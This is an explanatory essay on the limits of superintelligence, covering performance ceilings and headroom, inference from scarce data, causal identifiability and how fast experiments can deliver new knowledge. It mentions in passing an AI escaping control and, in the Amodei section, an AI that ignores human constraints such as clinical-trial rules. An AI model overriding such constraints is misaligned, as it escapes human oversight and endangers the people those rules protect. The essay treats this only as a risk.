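# Limits on superintelligence: knowledge, resources and the prediction of human behaviour

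## The claim and the kinds of limit it contains

Superintelligence usually means an AI far more capable than any human. Most writing on the subject concerns its power, including what it could invent, whether it might escape control and how fast it would change the economy. A smaller body of work examines what such an AI could not do, or could not do quickly. This work aims to correct an idea older than computers. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every thing in it, and could analyse all this data. For such an intellect, Laplace wrote, "nothing would be uncertain and the future, as the past, would be present". Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, quote the passage as the most fundamental reason for supposing that a superintelligence could excel at anything.

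Laplace gave the intellect the laws of nature, complete data about the present, and the capacity to work out the consequences. Greater intelligence directly supplies that capacity and helps in finding the laws, but it does much less to supply the data. Even small gaps in the data soon ruin forecasts of a chaotic system, in which small uncertainties about the present grow exponentially with time.

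Few people who take superintelligence seriously claim as much for it as Laplace did for the imagined intellect. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence threatens everyone alive. Yet in an online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, they accept that predicting the physical world often means designing and running experiments, and that no finite mind is perfectly efficient. The AI safety researcher Daniel Dewey, in an excerpt Conn (2015) published as *The Superintelligence Control Problem*, wrote that physics and computational complexity impose fundamental limits on any intelligent system, and that human brains are probably far from them. Both sides agree that limits exist but disagree about how much they matter.

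Definitions of superintelligence vary in strength. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an intellect that far surpasses the cleverest people in almost every area, from social skills to wisdom and creativity in science. Heninger and Johnson allow any amount of cognitive ability, memory and computing power, subject only to the laws of physics, because whatever limits that machine also limits every weaker one. Under both definitions, a superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual task but obeys the laws of physics. This physical constraint already rules out Laplace's intellect, since no physical instrument measures with perfect precision.

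### Ceiling, rate limit and headroom

People who say that superintelligence has limits may mean that it faces a ceiling, a rate limit or small headroom. A ceiling is the best result that any agent could reach at a task, however intelligent. A rate limit is a bound on how fast an agent can reach a result, and leaves open whether the agent can reach it at all. Headroom is the distance between the best human performance and the ceiling. If it is small, the best people already perform close to the ceiling, and no machine could do much better.

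There is a limit to how well tic-tac-toe can be played, and people have already reached it. Anyone can learn in an afternoon never to lose, so Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* concludes that a program with perfect play is not superhuman at the game.

A fair lottery also has no headroom, for a different reason. If a thousand tickets have equal chances, nobody can pick the winner more than one time in a thousand on average, and choosing blindly does just as well. Forecasting the draw is no easier. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that the natural way to score a forecaster is by the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, because this rule rewards honest probabilities. With a fair coin, the simplest lottery, a forecaster who gives each side one half scores log₂(0.5) = −1 on every toss. One who gives heads 0.8 and tails 0.2 scores −0.32 on heads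 and −2.32 on tails, which averages −1.32. Any departure from one half lowers the average, so −1 is the best anyone can average without more information about the coin.

Chess is the standard example of large headroom. TechSpot puts the program Stockfish at a rating of about 3653, nearly 800 points above the peak of Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest human player. Under chess's Elo system, a player who is d points weaker can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) per game, with a draw counting as half a point. For a gap of 800 points, that is 1/101, or about one point in a hundred games. This figure is rough because engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines. The programs are still improving. Stockfish's developers report a gain of up to 44 points from version 18 to version 19.

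Even so, chess has a ceiling, because the game is finite and every position has a best move. The full table of best moves is far too large for anyone to compute. Frederic Friedel, in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, expects that no player or program will ever pass an Elo rating of about 4000, and that a million times more processors would not make an engine a million times stronger. If Friedel is right, the best human is some 1,100 points below the ceiling and Stockfish has already covered about two thirds of that gap. His estimate partly reflects the rating scale, which measures results against opponents, not distance from perfect play.

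Speed has to be considered separately from correctness. A person and a computer can both multiply two numbers correctly, so neither can improve on the other's answer, but Arbital points out that the computer can do it billions of times faster. Growing bacteria in a dish, by contrast, takes days for a student and would take days for a superintelligence using the same method.

A ceiling also depends on how the task is defined. *Rich domain*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, ranks tasks from simple to rich. It puts tic-tac-toe as a set of rules at the bottom and "real-world tic-tac-toe" above both chess and Go, presumably because a player at a real table can distract or bribe the opponent. Similarly, nobody can guess the numbers in a fair lottery better than chance, but someone might tamper with the machine that draws them. Anyone who asserts a ceiling therefore has to say what information and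 actions the task allows.

### Four arguments for limits

The arguments that follow lead to different kinds of limit. One concerns scientific discovery.

1. The data that exist at a given time often fit several rival theories.
2. Only new observations can then show which theory is right.
3. Many observations take a minimum time, and some cannot begin until others have ended.
4. Therefore some discoveries have to wait for observations, however intelligent the discoverer.

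This is a rate limit. How much it slows an AI down depends mostly on how often the existing data already contain the answer.

Another argument starts from energy and materials.

1. Every calculation, experiment and machine takes energy, materials and equipment.
2. At any moment an AI has a finite supply of these, and enlarging the supply takes time.
3. Better design reduces what a result requires, but physics sets a minimum that no design can go below.
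4. Therefore an AI can achieve only a finite amount by any given date.

Hardly anyone disputes the conclusion. It is also very weak as it stands, because a finite amount can still be enormous.

The argument about predicting people depends on what an AI can observe.

1. A detailed forecast of what a person will do depends on facts about that person's brain, history and surroundings.
2. An outside observer has only speech, actions and records to go on.
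3. Two people can match in all of these and still differ inwardly, in ways that later lead them to act differently.
4. Therefore forecasts of individual behaviour have a ceiling below certainty, and better reasoning from the same records cannot raise it.

The conclusion about predicting human behaviour sets an upper limit on accuracy but leaves open how far an AI could surpass people. People are not very good at predicting one another, so an AI could fall well short of certainty and still do much better than any human judge.

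The last argument supposes that an AI wants to help.

1. An AI that sets out to improve lives needs some measure of how well a life is going.
2. The measures that exist are proxy measures, such as survey answers, which stand in for what people actually value.
3. Researchers understand only poorly how closely these measures follow wellbeing and what causes wellbeing to rise.
4. An AI that pushes hard on a proxy measure may raise it without improving anyone's life.
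5. Therefore great intelligence does not by itself enable an AI to make lives better.

Part of the difficulty in this case is with the goal itself rather than the means of reaching it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that predictions can be scored against reality, but there is no agreed way to score goodness.

In *The Structure of Opacity*, the blogger rfarell (2025) similarly sorts questions by whether they need a better idea, resources, data, a settlement between conflicting preferences, or a long computation with no shortcut. A superintelligence would be very good at answering questions that need a better idea. But, as rfarell admits, people often learn which kind of question they face only after searching for a shortcut and failing to find one.

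### Kelly, Amodei and the case for headroom

The technology writer Kevin Kelly is a well-known advocate of the argument about discovery. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) calls the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism". He argues that no mind could work out how the human body functions just by reading the existing literature and thinking about it. He adds that nobody can speed up the metabolism of cells, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a collider.

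That last claim is stronger than necessary for the argument, since old data may hold results that nobody has noticed. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives an example from biology. Scientists had known since the 1980s of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei attributes the delay to a lack of insight. Laboratory work surely caused some of it too, because researchers first had to find out how the system worked, so the example partly supports both sides.

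Kelly concedes that AI would speed up discovery significantly and denies only that the results would be instant, which is a claim about a rate limit. Kelly also makes a much bolder suggestion about headroom. Since temperature, space and speed are all finite, Kelly argues, intelligence must be finite too, and "Why can't we be at the maximum?" But a finite maximum need not be anywhere near the human level, and in chess machines already exceed us. Kelly also objects that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Bostrom's definition largely avoids this objection by comparing humans and machines field by field. An engineering doubt remains about whether one system could lead in every field at once, given that after two centuries of industry no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*,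 a reply to Kelly, found the case unconvincing and held it almost certain that machine intelligence will eventually surpass ours.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei tried to say more exactly where intelligence stops helping. He imagines an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He rejects both the idea that such a system would transform the world in seconds or days and the idea that it would add very little. He thinks the useful concept is the economist's marginal return, meaning the extra output from one more unit of an input while the other inputs stay fixed. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Likewise, more intelligence adds little where something else is scarce, and Amodei lists five things that may be scarce.

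The speed of the outside world is a rate limit, because cells and animals develop at their own pace and many experiments have to follow one another. The need for data is a separate factor. Particle physicists already have more theories than their accelerators can test, and a superintelligence might help mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Intrinsic complexity is a low ceiling. Amodei thinks that even an incredibly powerful AI could forecast a chaotic system only marginally further ahead than people can now. Constraints from humans, such as the rules for clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits, limit an AI that respects them. He describes an AI that ignores them as a matter of risk. Physical laws are the last factor and the only one he treats as absolute.

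The other limits may loosen as an AI works on them, for instance by finding ways to learn from cell cultures what now requires live animals. Amodei guesses that biology will make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that it could make 100 years of progress in one year, but is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10. These two judgements are consistent if the main obstacle is delay. In that case, a certain number of experiments must run in sequence before much can happen, but then many projects can run in parallel.

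In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise a different point, arguing that human brains are nowhere near the limits of physical possibility and that machines could get close to them. They compare transistors, which switch billions of times a second, with the fastest neurons, which fire about a hundred times a second. Even if a machine needed a thousand transistor steps in sequence to do the work of one firing, it could think 10⁹ / (10² × 10³) = 10,000 times faster than a person and get through a year of human thought in about 53 minutes. This shows that thinking could be much faster, but physical processes would still take time. A week-long laboratory experiment would still last a week, during which the machine could do the equivalent of about 190 years of human thinking.

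The evidence on quality of thought is less direct. MIRI's *The Problem*, from the research institute both men are associated with, observes that evolution did not shape brains for science and that the width of the birth canal restricted their size. It also cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with no knowledge of Go and surpassed every human player in three days. But Go has exact rules, and a program can practise against itself entirely on a computer. According to Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, Bostrom treated the earlier defeat of humans at chess as the start of a pattern that would extend to scientific discovery and even military conquest. Much of the disagreement is about whether such tasks depend only on skill, as chess does, or also involve a good deal of chance.

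*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), a parody published three weeks before Kelly's essay, gives seven mock proofs that no machine could ever be larger than a human being. One argues that "human-level largeness" has no meaning because nobody can say whether largeness means height, weight or volume. Another relies on the fact that people can stand on each other's shoulders. A footnote dismisses lamp posts as larger than humans only "in narrow dimensions". The parody does not refute Kelly, who could fairly answer that minds are harder to rank than bodies. But it does expose the mistake of assuming that a limit must be close to the human level. Physics sets a maximum size for machines, yet a large cargo ship outweighs a person more than a million times over. Anyone who argues that a superintelligence would do little better than people at a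 task such as drug design or persuasion has to estimate where the ceiling for that task lies.

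## How much can be inferred from limited data

Kelly's remark that much smarter physicists would learn nothing new without a collider assumes that people have already learned most of what they can from existing observations. Yudkowsky had argued nearly the opposite in his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*. It is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand has Einstein's ability. One night, stars begin to brighten or dim, one star each second, always by a factor of 256. Each change supplies at most one bit of information, enough to halve a set of equally likely possibilities. The changes stop after seven weeks, at a total of 4,194,304, and no more follow for ten years.

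People on Earth spend the ten years thinking. They notice regularities in the message, arrange it as a grid and end up with two main theories. The grid could be a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, or it could encode a cellular automaton, a system of cells that change according to simple rules. The first 128 bits of the second grid are enough for them to decide in favour of the picture theory. The third grid contains information about acceleration that makes them greatly revise the physics they had inferred, but the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected. The humans represent the superintelligence, since more than a hundred thousand years of their thinking fit into one minute of the senders' time.

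Yudkowsky's story is meant to show that even Einstein used sensory data very inefficiently. In it, an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time, by the third frame. Yudkowsky says the theory might rank below Newton's at that stage, but would still be "a hypothesis under direct consideration".

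The third frame matters because measuring acceleration requires at least three positions. If the apple is at heights y₁, y₂ and y₃ in frames a time Δt apart, its acceleration is (y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁)/Δt². At 30 frames a second, Earth's gravity makes the expression in brackets about 1.1 centimetres in magnitude, which a webcam can easily detect.

### What the mathematics allows

A simple count supports Yudkowsky. A record of n yes-or-no observations can take 2ⁿ forms, and it cannot separate hypotheses that predict the same record, so it can separate at most 2ⁿ hypotheses. Twenty observations can separate at most about a million, and each further observation doubles that limit. A small webcam image of 640 by 480 pixels, with 24 bits for each pixel's colour, contains about 7.4 million bits, so three contain about 22 million. The equations of general relativity and the definitions they need would fit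 on a few pages, or some tens of thousands of bits. Three frames therefore contain more than enough bits to pick out one theory of that length from all the others, provided that the bits bear on the question.

Most bits of data do not halve the remaining possibilities. According to Yudkowsky, one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the probability still spread over the remaining hypotheses. Suppose that each hypothesis predicts the next bit with certainty, and that those predicting a 1 have a combined probability p. Seeing a 1 eliminates 1 − p of the total and seeing a 0 eliminates p, so the average loss is 2p(1 − p). This is at most one half, when p is one half, and only about 0.02 when p is 0.99. Neighbouring pixels on a red apple are nearly always the same red, so a reasoner who expects this learns almost nothing from each new one. titotal, a blogger and computational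 physicist who wrote a reply to Yudkowsky's story, gives the extreme case of a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with the lens cap on.

The strongest mathematical result supporting Yudkowsky's view comes from Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 described an ideal method for predicting a string of binary digits. The method considers every process a computer program could carry out and gives each a starting weight that halves with every extra bit in its shortest program. It then predicts by taking a weighted average of the processes' predictions, which *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls a Bayes mixture. As digits arrive, processes that predicted them badly lose weight.

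Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for the true process. That process is part of the mixture, with a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ, so the mixture gives any record at least 2⁻ᴷ times the probability that the true process gives it. The natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities can therefore never exceed K ln 2. On average, this logarithm is the sum of the gaps between the two sets of predictions, one gap for each digit. Each gap, in turn, is at least twice the squared difference between the predicted probability and the true one. It follows that

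total expected squared error ≤ (K ln 2)/2,

however long the record becomes. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives this bound and adds others on the number of wrong guesses.

For K = 1,000, the bound on the total squared error is about 347. A prediction that is off by 0.5 adds 0.25 to the total, so the ideal predictor can be that wrong at most about 1,390 times on average, even over an endless record. A simple process therefore needs little data. For a process whose shortest program has 10¹² bits, the bound is about 3.5 × 10¹¹, which guarantees nothing about the first 350 billion predictions because no squared error can exceed 1. The first grid in Yudkowsky's story has about four million bits, some 80,000 times too few for this bound to become informative. A full description of one person might require a similarly long program.

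K covers everything that shapes the record. For a webcam, that includes the lens, the lighting and the shape of the apple as well as the law of gravity, so a short law does not by itself make K small. The bound also applies only to prediction, and *A Philosophical Treatise* observes that a reasoner can predict well without identifying the true process. For example, a rule that apples speed up by 9.8 metres per second every second predicts the frames of a falling apple as accurately as Newton or Einstein could, but it contains no theory of what gravity is.

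Nobody can build Solomonoff's predictor, because it is uncomputable. Some programs print the data seen so far and then run forever without printing anything else, and no general procedure can detect all of them. A computer can approximate the predictor but can't determine how close the approximation is. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, adds that many computable problems are also impractical to solve. A map contains everything needed to find the shortest route through 200 cities, but trying every route would take longer than the age of the universe. The essay therefore distinguishes between the most that anyone could infer from given data and what a real system manages to infer.

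Yudkowsky accepts most of this. In the story, he calls Solomonoff's method "only a formalism" and cautiously bets that not even a superintelligence will come close to using its sensory data efficiently. But he rejects the assumption, familiar from the dispute with Kelly, that a limit must lie close to the human level. The mathematics establishes that the limit on inference is far above human practice in general, but how far above it is for a particular question depends on what the data contain.

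### Two apples and a breeze

titotal asks what a few frames of apples and grass do contain. The reply grants a good deal. From two frames in which an apple turns slightly, a superintelligence could work out that there are solid objects in three dimensions, and from a third frame that their motion accelerates. Further frames confirm the acceleration but soon add very little. The twenty-first frame shows hardly anything that the first twenty did not.

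Newton's theory goes much further than acceleration, holding that all masses attract one another with a force proportional to the product of the masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. titotal puts the force between two 0.1 kg apples half a metre apart at about 2 × 10⁻¹² newtons. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, some ten billion times as much. Averaging over a huge number of videos would not necessarily reveal the attraction between the apples, because they alter the flow of air between them when side by side, which could push them together in the same way each time. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the eighteenth century, but he needed balls of about 160 kg, a delicate torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

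The frames also fit many other theories. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or objects might respond to some unseen property similar to electric charge. Newton's explanation requires an object outside the picture that is about 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) heavier than an apple, so a reasoner who prefers simple explanations has little reason to rank it first. Even a reasoner who did would need to see the apple fall from very different distances to choose an inverse-square law over an inverse-cube law.

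General relativity is even harder to infer. The evidence that favoured it over Newton's theory included a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, and the bending of starlight near the Sun by 1.75 arcseconds, about a two-thousandth of a degree. For an apple falling at one metre per second, relativistic corrections are roughly the square of the ratio of its speed to the speed of light, or about one part in 10¹⁷, which is too small for any webcam to detect.

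titotal's last point is a trick. The apple and the grass that illustrate the reply are computer graphics, and the software that made them used neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's. So pictures of this sort can exist in a world without either. A defender of Yudkowsky might answer that a good hypothesis has to account for the existence of apples and cameras as well as for the fall, and that rich physical laws may do this more economically than a long list of special rules. This is a fair point about an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power. It would still take an enormous calculation to get from candidate laws of physics to apples, and nobody has shown that three frames would then favour general relativity.

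Much of the disagreement comes from the word "consideration". Solomonoff's predictor gives every computable hypothesis some weight, so in the weakest sense it considers general relativity before the first frame arrives. That does not give it grounds for believing the theory. Suppose that general relativity takes 100 bits more to specify than a rule of constant acceleration. The predictor then starts with odds of 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, or about 10³⁰ to 1, in favour of the simpler rule. If both hypotheses predict the frames equally well, seeing the frames does not change those odds.

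titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the reasoner would think Newton's theory highly probable after three frames and general relativity fairly probable after one frame of each picture, and admits that this is only one reading. Against that reading the reply succeeds. It does not refute the weaker claim that a superintelligence would think of general relativity very early, which is worth something, because whoever has thought of a theory can look for the observation that would test it. But the weaker claim gives the apple almost no work to do. A mathematician with no webcam could also write down Einstein's equations, and titotal remarks that a monkey at a typewriter could write down Newton's equations for gravity without having deduced them. The difference between considering and believing accounts for most of the dispute. What remains is Yudkowsky's suggestion that Newton's theory would already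 lead the field, and here titotal has the better case.

### Causes that passive data cannot settle

The breeze is a problem of precision, which better instruments could solve. Some questions would stay open even with perfect instruments and unlimited observations of the same kind. A fact or cause is identifiable if enough data of the available kind could establish it. If it is not identifiable, neither more data of that kind nor more thought about them can establish it.

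Suppose exercise and mood are each measured on a scale with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. In one possible world, exercise affects mood, and mood equals 0.6 times exercise plus random variation that follows a bell curve with a variance of 0.64. In another, mood affects exercise, and exercise equals 0.6 times mood plus random variation of the same size. In both worlds, exercise and mood follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.6. Any given set of observations is equally probable in either world, so even a trillion records would not change a reasoner's odds between the two.

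A randomised experiment distinguishes the two worlds. If researchers assign people at random to an exercise level of 2, their average mood rises to 1.2 in the first world and stays at 0 in the second. Randomising works because how much people exercise no longer depends on what normally determines it, including their mood and any hidden cause of both, such as good health.

Data collected without intervening can sometimes show which of two variables causes the other. Under suitable assumptions, random variation that does not follow a bell curve may indicate the direction. A third variable can also help. If rain and a sprinkler both wet a lawn but are otherwise unconnected, they are unrelated across all days but related across the days when the lawn is wet. On a wet day, learning that it did not rain makes it more likely that the sprinkler was on. This pattern identifies the wet lawn as their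 common effect. A superintelligence would presumably notice many more such clues than people do, so human failure to settle a causal question from existing records does not prove that it cannot be done.

*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) gives the number of experiments needed to find which of N variables directly cause others when existing data don't settle the question. If an experimenter can randomise only one variable at a time, N − 1 experiments are enough, and in the worst case all of them are necessary. If the experimenter can randomise any number at once, log₂(N) + 1 are enough, rounded down where N is not a power of two.

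Dividing the variables into groups reduces the number of experiments needed. To find the direction of influence between two variables, an experimenter must randomise one and leave the other alone. The experimenter numbers the variables in binary and, in the first experiment, randomises all those whose first digit is 1. The second experiment randomises those whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment randomises one of them and not the other. A final round of passive observation shows which pairs are directly connected.

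For 20,000 variables, roughly the number of protein-coding human genes, this comes to 15 experiments instead of 19,999. Real laboratories cannot randomise thousands of genes independently. If each experiment can randomise at most 16 variables, Eberhardt and colleagues' formula for such cases gives 3,749 experiments.

These numbers apply to any experimenter, however intelligent. In the worst case, where every variable is directly connected to every other, choosing the next experiment cleverly does not reduce them. But the number of experiments required grows so slowly with N that it is hardly a severe limit in principle. The result also rests on generous assumptions: no hidden common causes, no feedback loops, no biased selection of cases, and samples large enough to show every statistical relation correctly. Living cells, for example, are full of feedback loops. Prior knowledge that rules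 out some causal arrangements can reduce the number of experiments. The result does not account for how long each experiment takes.

### Learners that miss what the data contain

In practice, a learner may also fail when the data are good enough. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on simulated planetary orbits. The training data contained ten million sequences and 20 billion tokens, the small units of data that such models process. The model predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

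The researchers then trained it further to output the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. The search found a different nonsensical formula, rather than Newton's law, for each of five sets of solar systems. In one, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of a planet's mass and not on distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the correct masses and relative positions, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

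*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to the model's built-in assumptions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, with a separate symbol for each, so the model started with no information about which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. Their model then learned to fit ellipses, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had done before Newton. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it could no longer fit a curve to the whole past orbit, and it developed an internal representation of Newton's forces.

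Orbits of this kind were therefore informative enough to lead a learner to Newton's forces, and only suitable starting assumptions had been missing. This favours Yudkowsky's view that learners can waste a great deal of evidence. But Liu and colleagues already knew the law they hoped the model would find, and knew that in Newton's mechanics the next state depends only on the immediate past. A system exploring unknown physics would not have that knowledge to guide it.

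In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, asked whether a model trained only on what people knew in 1911 could rediscover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel et al., 2026) proposes judging AI systems by whether they can independently rediscover past breakthroughs. Early attempts have mostly failed. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) describes an independent researcher who trained a model on texts from before 1900 and told it about experiments that people of the time could have performed. When asked about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses. This is close to the idea of the photon, but the model did not develop it, and it usually only imitated the language of old physics.

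Later knowledge is hard to keep out of such tests. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model trained on texts from before 1931 and describes models of this type as free of later knowledge by construction. Yet 张 reports that their team found a model with a 1930 cutoff sometimes answering questions about the 1950s correctly, because archives contain wrongly dated documents. Such leaks would make a model look more inventive than it is, so they cannot explain the failures, but the models' small size might. At 13 billion parameters, talkie is far smaller than the leading models of 2026, so its difficulties are weak evidence about a superintelligence.

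Einstein's success shows that the observations available in 1911 were enough to arrive at general relativity. Astronomers had by then known about Mercury's odd orbit for half a century. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues from this history that Einstein cannot have found the theory by generalising from observations, because there were too few, or by deduction, because its axioms were new. Zahavy attributes the discovery to abduction, which means inventing a hypothesis that would explain the facts, and considers language models structurally incapable of it. If Zahavy is right about the history, a mind can infer a great deal from scarce data, which is roughly what Yudkowsky claimed. The claim about language models is less secure. In May 2026 an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The economist and computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan, one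 of Vafa's co-authors, called this real conceptual progress but noted that it combined ideas already in the literature. The result is also in mathematics, the field where a shortage of observations matters least.

### Self-improvement and the written record

If an AI can reason badly about good data, it can presumably also improve its reasoning. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) examines how far that could take it, in response to Bostrom's model of intelligence growth. Bostrom modelled the rate of growth as the effort put into improving an AI's intelligence divided by recalcitrance, the resistance to improvement. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall points out that recalcitrance may also rise, for instance because the easiest improvements come first. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence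 while effort does the same, intelligence grows linearly and there is no explosion.

To find out which case applies, Benthall looks at prediction, on the grounds that almost any goal requires it. In a Bayesian model, where a reasoner starts with prior probabilities and updates them on data, only four things affect how well it predicts.

| Factor | Can the AI improve it by changing itself? |
|---|---|
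| Accuracy of the calculation | Yes, until the calculation is perfect |
| Speed of the calculation | Yes, up to the limit of its hardware |
| Prior probabilities | No, because without data it has no basis for choosing better ones |
| Data | No, because it must interact with the world to get more |

An AI that only rewrites its own code will therefore run out of improvements, and further progress depends on hardware and data from outside. This is true of ideal Bayesian reasoners, but real systems are not ideal and may have a great deal of room to improve on the first two rows. The third is also less rigid than it looks. Liu and colleagues made a model better at physics by changing its design, which amounts to changing its prior. An AI could try many designs and keep whichever predicts best. Benthall could fairly reply that this is learning from data, and that it works only to the extent that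 the designs differ in how well they predict the available data. Benthall calls the argument "not a decisive argument" against an intelligence explosion, although the paper's abstract rejects the possibility more firmly.

A real AI would start with far more than three frames of an apple, because a system trained on the internet begins with centuries of observations. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* treats stored knowledge as the normal way for an intelligent system to get around the limits on inference. A system can infer more from each new observation when it already has useful concepts to apply to it. In a small example of this, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on no text written after 1930 could write some correct programs in Python, a computer language from the 1990s, after seeing a few sample programs.

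The written record also makes identifiability less of a problem. An AI that only reads is a passive observer, but much of what it reads describes experiments in which other people intervened. It can learn Cavendish's result without his balance, and it doesn't have to run a randomised trial of exercise if researchers have already published data from one. People are slow to combine such results across fields, and CRISPR may be one case where the relevant findings went unused for years. titotal concedes that a real AI would be far less constrained than the one with the webcam, and could make much faster progress than people did from the same information.

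An AI cannot use the existing record to learn the outcome of an experiment that nobody has run, unless existing theory already determines it. A large archive may also be misleading. Benthall warns that a correct update on a biased sample can make predictions worse. Scientific journals are such a sample because they publish striking results more readily than failures. An AI could correct for some of this bias by studying how it arises. But if a hundred laboratories tested a compound and only the three that saw an effect wrote anything down, the other ninety-seven results are not on the internet, and the cheapest way to recover them may be to test the compound again.

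## How fast experiments can deliver new knowledge

Retesting a compound in a laboratory takes time, however quickly an AI reasons. The argument that discovery has a rate limit is based on such delays, which slow an AI down more when they make up a larger share of the work.

Computer designers use a formula, Amdahl's law, to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine. It applies equally well to research. Suppose a share p of a project's time goes on work that an AI can do s times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − p) + p/s, so

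speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If a ten-year project consists of three years of thinking and seven years of experiments, the fraction spent thinking, p, is 0.3. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people would finish the thinking in about 26 hours, but the experiments would still take seven years. The project's overall speed-up is 1/(0.7 + 0.0003), or about 1.43, and even infinitely fast thinking would not noticeably increase it.

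Yudkowsky and Soares use a shopping trip to make the same point in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*. A shopper spends two hours travelling on horseback and one hour in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travelling to 12 minutes, but the whole trip becomes only 2.5 times as fast, taking 72 minutes instead of 180. They accept that very fast minds would sometimes have to wait for results, but they think the analogy exaggerates the problem because a good enough thinker can also find ways to spend less time in the shop.

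Such savings greatly increase the speed-up that the formula gives. If the AI in the ten-year project could also halve the experimental time, the speed-up would be about 2.9. If it could cut the seven years to one, the speed-up would be about ten, which is the pace Amodei expects in biology. Thinking a million times faster instead of a thousand would add almost nothing, so the speed-up depends mainly on how far intelligence can reduce the time that experiments take.

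### Luuk's model of discovery

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) built a model in which intelligence saves time only by avoiding useless experiments. Luuk works in research at the drug company Pfizer.

In the model, an agent faces a pool of hypotheses and tests them one at a time. A fraction r of the hypotheses are productive, meaning that a test would confirm them and increase what the agent can do. The agent's intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β the agent picks the best productive hypothesis. Otherwise it picks at random and succeeds with probability r. Its chance of success on each test is therefore

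π(β) = β + (1 − β)r.

Every test takes the same time, whoever chose it. A more intelligent agent therefore reaches its next discovery faster than a less intelligent one by the factor

M = (β_high + (1 − β_high)r) / (β_low + (1 − β_low)r).

Suppose one agent has β = 0.9, the other has β = 0.1, and a tenth of the hypotheses are productive. Their chances of success on each test are 0.91 and 0.19. The more intelligent agent needs 1.1 tests on average for each discovery and the other needs 5.3, so M is about 4.8.

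The speed-up, M, grows as productive hypotheses become rarer. When every hypothesis is productive, M is 1, because even a random choice succeeds. When one in a hundred is productive, M is about 8.3. As they become rarer still, M approaches but never reaches 9, the ratio of the two levels of intelligence (0.9 to 0.1). This ratio limits the speed-up no matter how hard the problem is.

The ceiling of nine follows from Luuk's choice of 0.1 as β for an ordinary agent, but nobody has measured β for human scientists. If people went straight to the best hypothesis only once in ten thousand attempts, the ceiling would be 9,000, though an agent could get close to it only where productive hypotheses were much rarer than that. This may be the case in drug chemistry, where Luuk cites an estimate of about 10³³ drug-like molecules. Without a figure for human scientists, the formula doesn't show that a superintelligence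 would be only a few times faster than people.

Luuk also simulated agents working through 100 hypotheses, where the value of accepting one depended on which others the agent had accepted. An agent could not test some hypotheses until it had confirmed others. The pool contained nine useless hypotheses for every real one, and each agent began with a tenth of the real ones already confirmed. A test took one unit of time in the digital setting and 100 in the physical setting. The table gives the average time over 100 runs for an agent to make every discovery open to it.

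| Agent | Digital setting | Physical setting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (β = 0.1) | 90.3 | 8,753 |
| Superintelligent (β = 0.9) | 10.5 | 979 |
| Perfect selector (β = 1) | 9.4 | 902 |

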